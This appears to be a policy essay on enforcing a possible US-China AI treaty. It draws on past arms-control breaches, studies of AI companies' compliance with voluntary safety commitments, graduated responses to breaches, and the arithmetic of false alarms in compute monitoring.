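The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but the convention had no inspectors, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

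The R Street Institute considers the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention worse than the collapse of the naval treaties, because the states that complied did not foresee it. Their loss is hard to measure. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so it did not lose an arsenal because of the treaty. The people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. A secret AI programme could likewise endanger people in its own country first, since no outsider would test its models and officials could not properly warn the public about an accident they were hiding.

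Japan left the naval treaties openly. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, so the limits still applied until the end of 1936. In November 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, at nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons. The ship entered service in December 1941, so the other powers had seven years after the notice to respond. A new treaty in 1936 also let them exceed its limits if a state outside it did so, and in 1938 they raised the maximum size of their battleships to 45,000 tons.

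This history weakens R Street's claim that the treaty left the others at a disadvantage. When Japan gave notice, the United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed it, so tight budgets had also held it back. An AI agreement could copy both the notice period and the right to respond to outsiders. But notice is much less useful when a rival that already has the chips can complete a large training run in a month.

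The dispute over the INF Treaty shows how long a response can take after a state detects a breach. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials said Russia began flight tests of a banned missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. They said Russia fired it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, so each test could look lawful by itself.

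The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the accusation, later said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaches of its own. The treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001. By 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Concern about China, which the treaty did not bind, also influenced that decision. American intelligence had detected the breach, but the United States found no way to change Russia's behaviour while preserving the treaty.

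### How AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have made several sets of voluntary promises, and researchers have checked two of them in some detail. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, including commitments to test models, share information about risks and protect model parameters from theft. Apple joined in 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no requirements. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and requirement. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

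The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their parameters, and the other five met at most two of the three requirements for that commitment. The average for the commitment therefore cannot exceed 21%. The paper gives it as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible.

A company can get a low score without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish what they had done. A company that protects its parameters well also has reason to keep the details secret. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps it sell them.

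Wang and colleagues also found problems that had little to do with bad faith. Companies agreed to "empower" their safety teams, but the commitments didn't define the word, and unclear wording was a main reason the scorers disagreed. Some companies had promised to protect the parameters of advanced models even though they mostly didn't develop models.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In extreme cases, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

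Twelve of the 20 signatories published the safety framework they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that did not: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

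Publishing a framework is an easy standard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, weighted by how important the researchers considered them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the low scores reflect companies' choices rather than a lack of known methods. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

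These scores measure only what companies promised, and Stelling and colleagues give an example of a broken promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

Companies can also lower the standard by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that about 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Where developers had published accounts of their changes, readers could not have identified 64% of the changes from those accounts. The share was 30% on a looser test, which counted a change as identifiable if the account mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed.

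For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its levels. Weakened commitments went unmentioned 70% of the time, compared with 52% for strengthened ones. Zhu used AI models to help code the documents, and no other person independently checked the coding, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Two other AI models found a similar pattern in a sample of 50 commitments.

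*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces such problems to each laboratory defining safety, judging whether it has met its own definition and interpreting the results. The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still in one respect, because its wording is too weak for the companies to break. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments, points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

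### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

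Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of the language in the Chinese text was identical to the Seoul text. But the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model reaches one, while the Chinese text puts more emphasis on the security of data and infrastructure, and on models that anyone can download.

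There is less evidence on whether the Chinese companies complied. In July 2025 the organisers released a revised version and announced five more signatories. They also published summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described as "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies. Wang (2025) reported for the news site IT Home that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked institute that led the work, said it would promote compliance through disclosure and testing.

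*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments. A reader replied that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek had already disclosed how it was carrying out the first. The dispute shows that compliance is hard to assess when outsiders disagree about who has committed to what.

### What companies' behaviour says about states

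States' compliance with a treaty could differ from the companies' score of 53%, because the companies faced no inspectors or penalties, and no rival could withdraw something valuable if they failed. A treaty between the United States and China could provide all three. The studies also cover only what companies published, so they can't show whether a government would hide a military training run.

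They do suggest where a state would have trouble. Companies readily reported things that customers wanted to know, but gave little evidence of security work that outsiders can't see. A government would have the same problem proving that its developers had tested their models thoroughly. Governments could also weaken their rules quietly, as companies have done. Even with the treaty's text fixed, a national regulator could rewrite its guidance on which training stages count. Zhu proposes that companies list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. The two states could require the same of their regulators.

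Chinese companies' behaviour may reveal more about their government than American companies' behaviour does. Singer notes that the institute behind the Chinese commitments belongs to the industry ministry, and that earlier pledges by the same industry alliance became the basis for regulation. If Chinese companies ignored a safety promise for years, the government probably did not consider it a priority. If they kept it, that would prove less, because a government that can press companies to keep a promise could also later tell them to stop.

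### From a question to withdrawal

A treaty can set out a series of responses to a state's breach, so that its rival has options between ignoring the breach and ending the agreement. The rival would first ask, for instance, why a data centre is using more electricity than its declaration implies. The state could then correct the declaration. If the answer did not settle the matter, inspectors would visit the site.

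If the inspectors found a breach and the state did not remedy it, the other members could suspend some of its benefits, such as chip imports or access to a shared testing centre. The rival could also take countermeasures, which in international law means pressing the violator to comply by withholding something owed to it. For example, the rival might stop sending its own declarations. Countermeasures must be proportionate and temporary and may not involve force, and the rival normally has to ask the violator to comply first. For a material breach, the rival could suspend the whole treaty or withdraw from it.

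Each step takes time. Suppose monitors notice a suspicious run of 10²⁶ FLOP ten days after it starts. At the chip speed used throughout, the whole run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips or 289 days on 10,000. The table's time limits for the first five steps are plausible but invented, and the 12 months' notice of withdrawal comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Step | Time allowed | Ends on day | Run of 29 days | Run of 289 days |
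|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 days | 13 | 16 days left | 276 days left |
| Correction | 7 days | 20 | 9 days left | 269 days left |
| Inspection | 10 days | 30 | Run is over | 259 days left |
| Suspension of benefits | 14 days | 44 | Run is over | 245 days left |
| Countermeasures | 30 days | 74 | Run is over | 215 days left |
| Withdrawal | 12 months | 439 | Run is over | Run is over |

All the steps except withdrawal fit within the slower run. On the faster cluster, the inspection would end a day after the run did. The states could shorten the deadlines, but inspectors need visas, equipment and time to read records.

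A temporary hold would be a better solution. If the state had not explained the run by day 13, the operator would save a copy of the model and pause, with 16 days of training left, until the inspection ended on day 30. At $2 an hour for each chip, a 17-day hold on 100,000 chips would cost about $82 million. A rival might therefore request holds just to slow a competitor, so the treaty would need to limit how many each state could request or make the requesting state pay when an inspection found nothing.

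The testing duty allows more time. If a developer has trained a model but not released it, the two states can still keep it from the public while they investigate. That protects people from an untested model, but does little for a rival worried about what the other government will do with it in private.

### Help or coercion

Under the Montreal Protocol, the response to noncompliance starts with help. Another member, the secretariat or the struggling state itself can bring a case to a committee of ten member countries. The committee looks for an amicable solution and reports to the full membership, which can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

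In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied further aid to its progress, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000. This worked partly because Russia had admitted the problem, and because a few more years of production added only modestly to the damage to the ozone layer.

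A state that had secretly trained a powerful model would be unlikely to report itself, and five years of help would be far too slow. Help could also reward a government for pretending it could not comply. But it would suit a small country without trained inspectors, or a regulator that had misunderstood how to count training stages.

MIRI's draft relies much more on coercion. Scher and colleagues would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt work on superintelligence if necessary. They argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments already take strict measures against far smaller dangers. Someone who accepts their estimate of the danger could reasonably prefer a harsh response to a slow one.

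People who think the danger is smaller or less certain will object that a government might attack a data centre because of a mistaken report. Between two nuclear powers, the response could do more harm than the training run. Enforcement would also work only against weaker countries, because the United States and China could each veto it. And severe penalties would discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes.

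For the reference case, a sensible procedure would begin with help if a state reports its own failure, and with a hold and an inspection if its rival discovers an unexplained run. This would give a state that is merely confused a reason to report first, and would keep a cheating state from gaining time by asking for advice. Neither response would deter a state that expected one hidden run to give it a lasting lead.

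### When most alarms are false

Any of these responses may be imposed on a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites are breaking the rules. A check with the accuracy assumed earlier, which catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites, would flag 18 violators and 49 of the 980 compliant sites. Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites, or about 27%, would be breaking the rules.

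The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common violations are. If 20% of sites were breaking the rules, about 82% of alarms would be real, but if only 0.2% were, less than 4% would be. A single alarm is therefore weaker evidence of cheating when an agreement deters it well. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If errors were independent, an honest site checked every month would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

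An alarm is much more likely to be real if a second check confirms it. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 real alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 87% of the confirmed alarms will be real. However, the two checks together miss 3.8 of the 20 violators on average, while the first check alone missed 2. The checks must use different evidence, because reading the same electricity meter twice would repeat any error in it.

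Governments should therefore ask about an alarm before doing anything that would be hard to reverse. If a government imposed sanctions after every unconfirmed alarm, nearly three-quarters of the sanctions would fall on honest sites, and states that had kept to the agreement would have good reason to leave it.

### Comparing the two errors

Whether the monitors should wait for confirmation depends on what each error costs. If they ordered a 17-day hold after every unconfirmed alarm, and each site had 100,000 chips, the 49 holds on honest sites would cost about $4 billion. Waiting for the further check would avoid about 47 of those holds and save $3.8 billion, but it would let 1.8 more violators through on average. If a hold would prevent all the harm from a violation, the monitors should wait when a missed violation would cost less than about $2.1 billion and order the hold at once when it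 would cost more.

A hidden training run could do far more harm than a false alarm if it gave a rival a decisive military advantage or produced a model that helped someone start an epidemic. So could a dangerous model whose parameters the developer was about to publish. In these cases, the states should accept many false alarms.

A declaration that arrives ten days late, or a run that goes slightly over the threshold, usually harms the rival much less than a serious violation does. A government that missed one such lapse would probably have another chance to catch it if the lapses continued. A false accusation over a small lapse does more harm than missing one, because it stops honest work and makes the next real alarm easier to dismiss.

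The same comparison applies to duties that are stricter than necessary. A thousand unnecessary declarations at $1,000 each would cost $1 million a year, a small price for even a slight improvement in warning. But if 20 models a year each lost $150 million in revenue to 30 days of extra testing, the cost would be $3 billion. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the extra tests would be worth it only if they lowered the yearly chance of one by more than three percentage points. That seems unlikely for most models, but it may not be for a model close to an agreed danger level.
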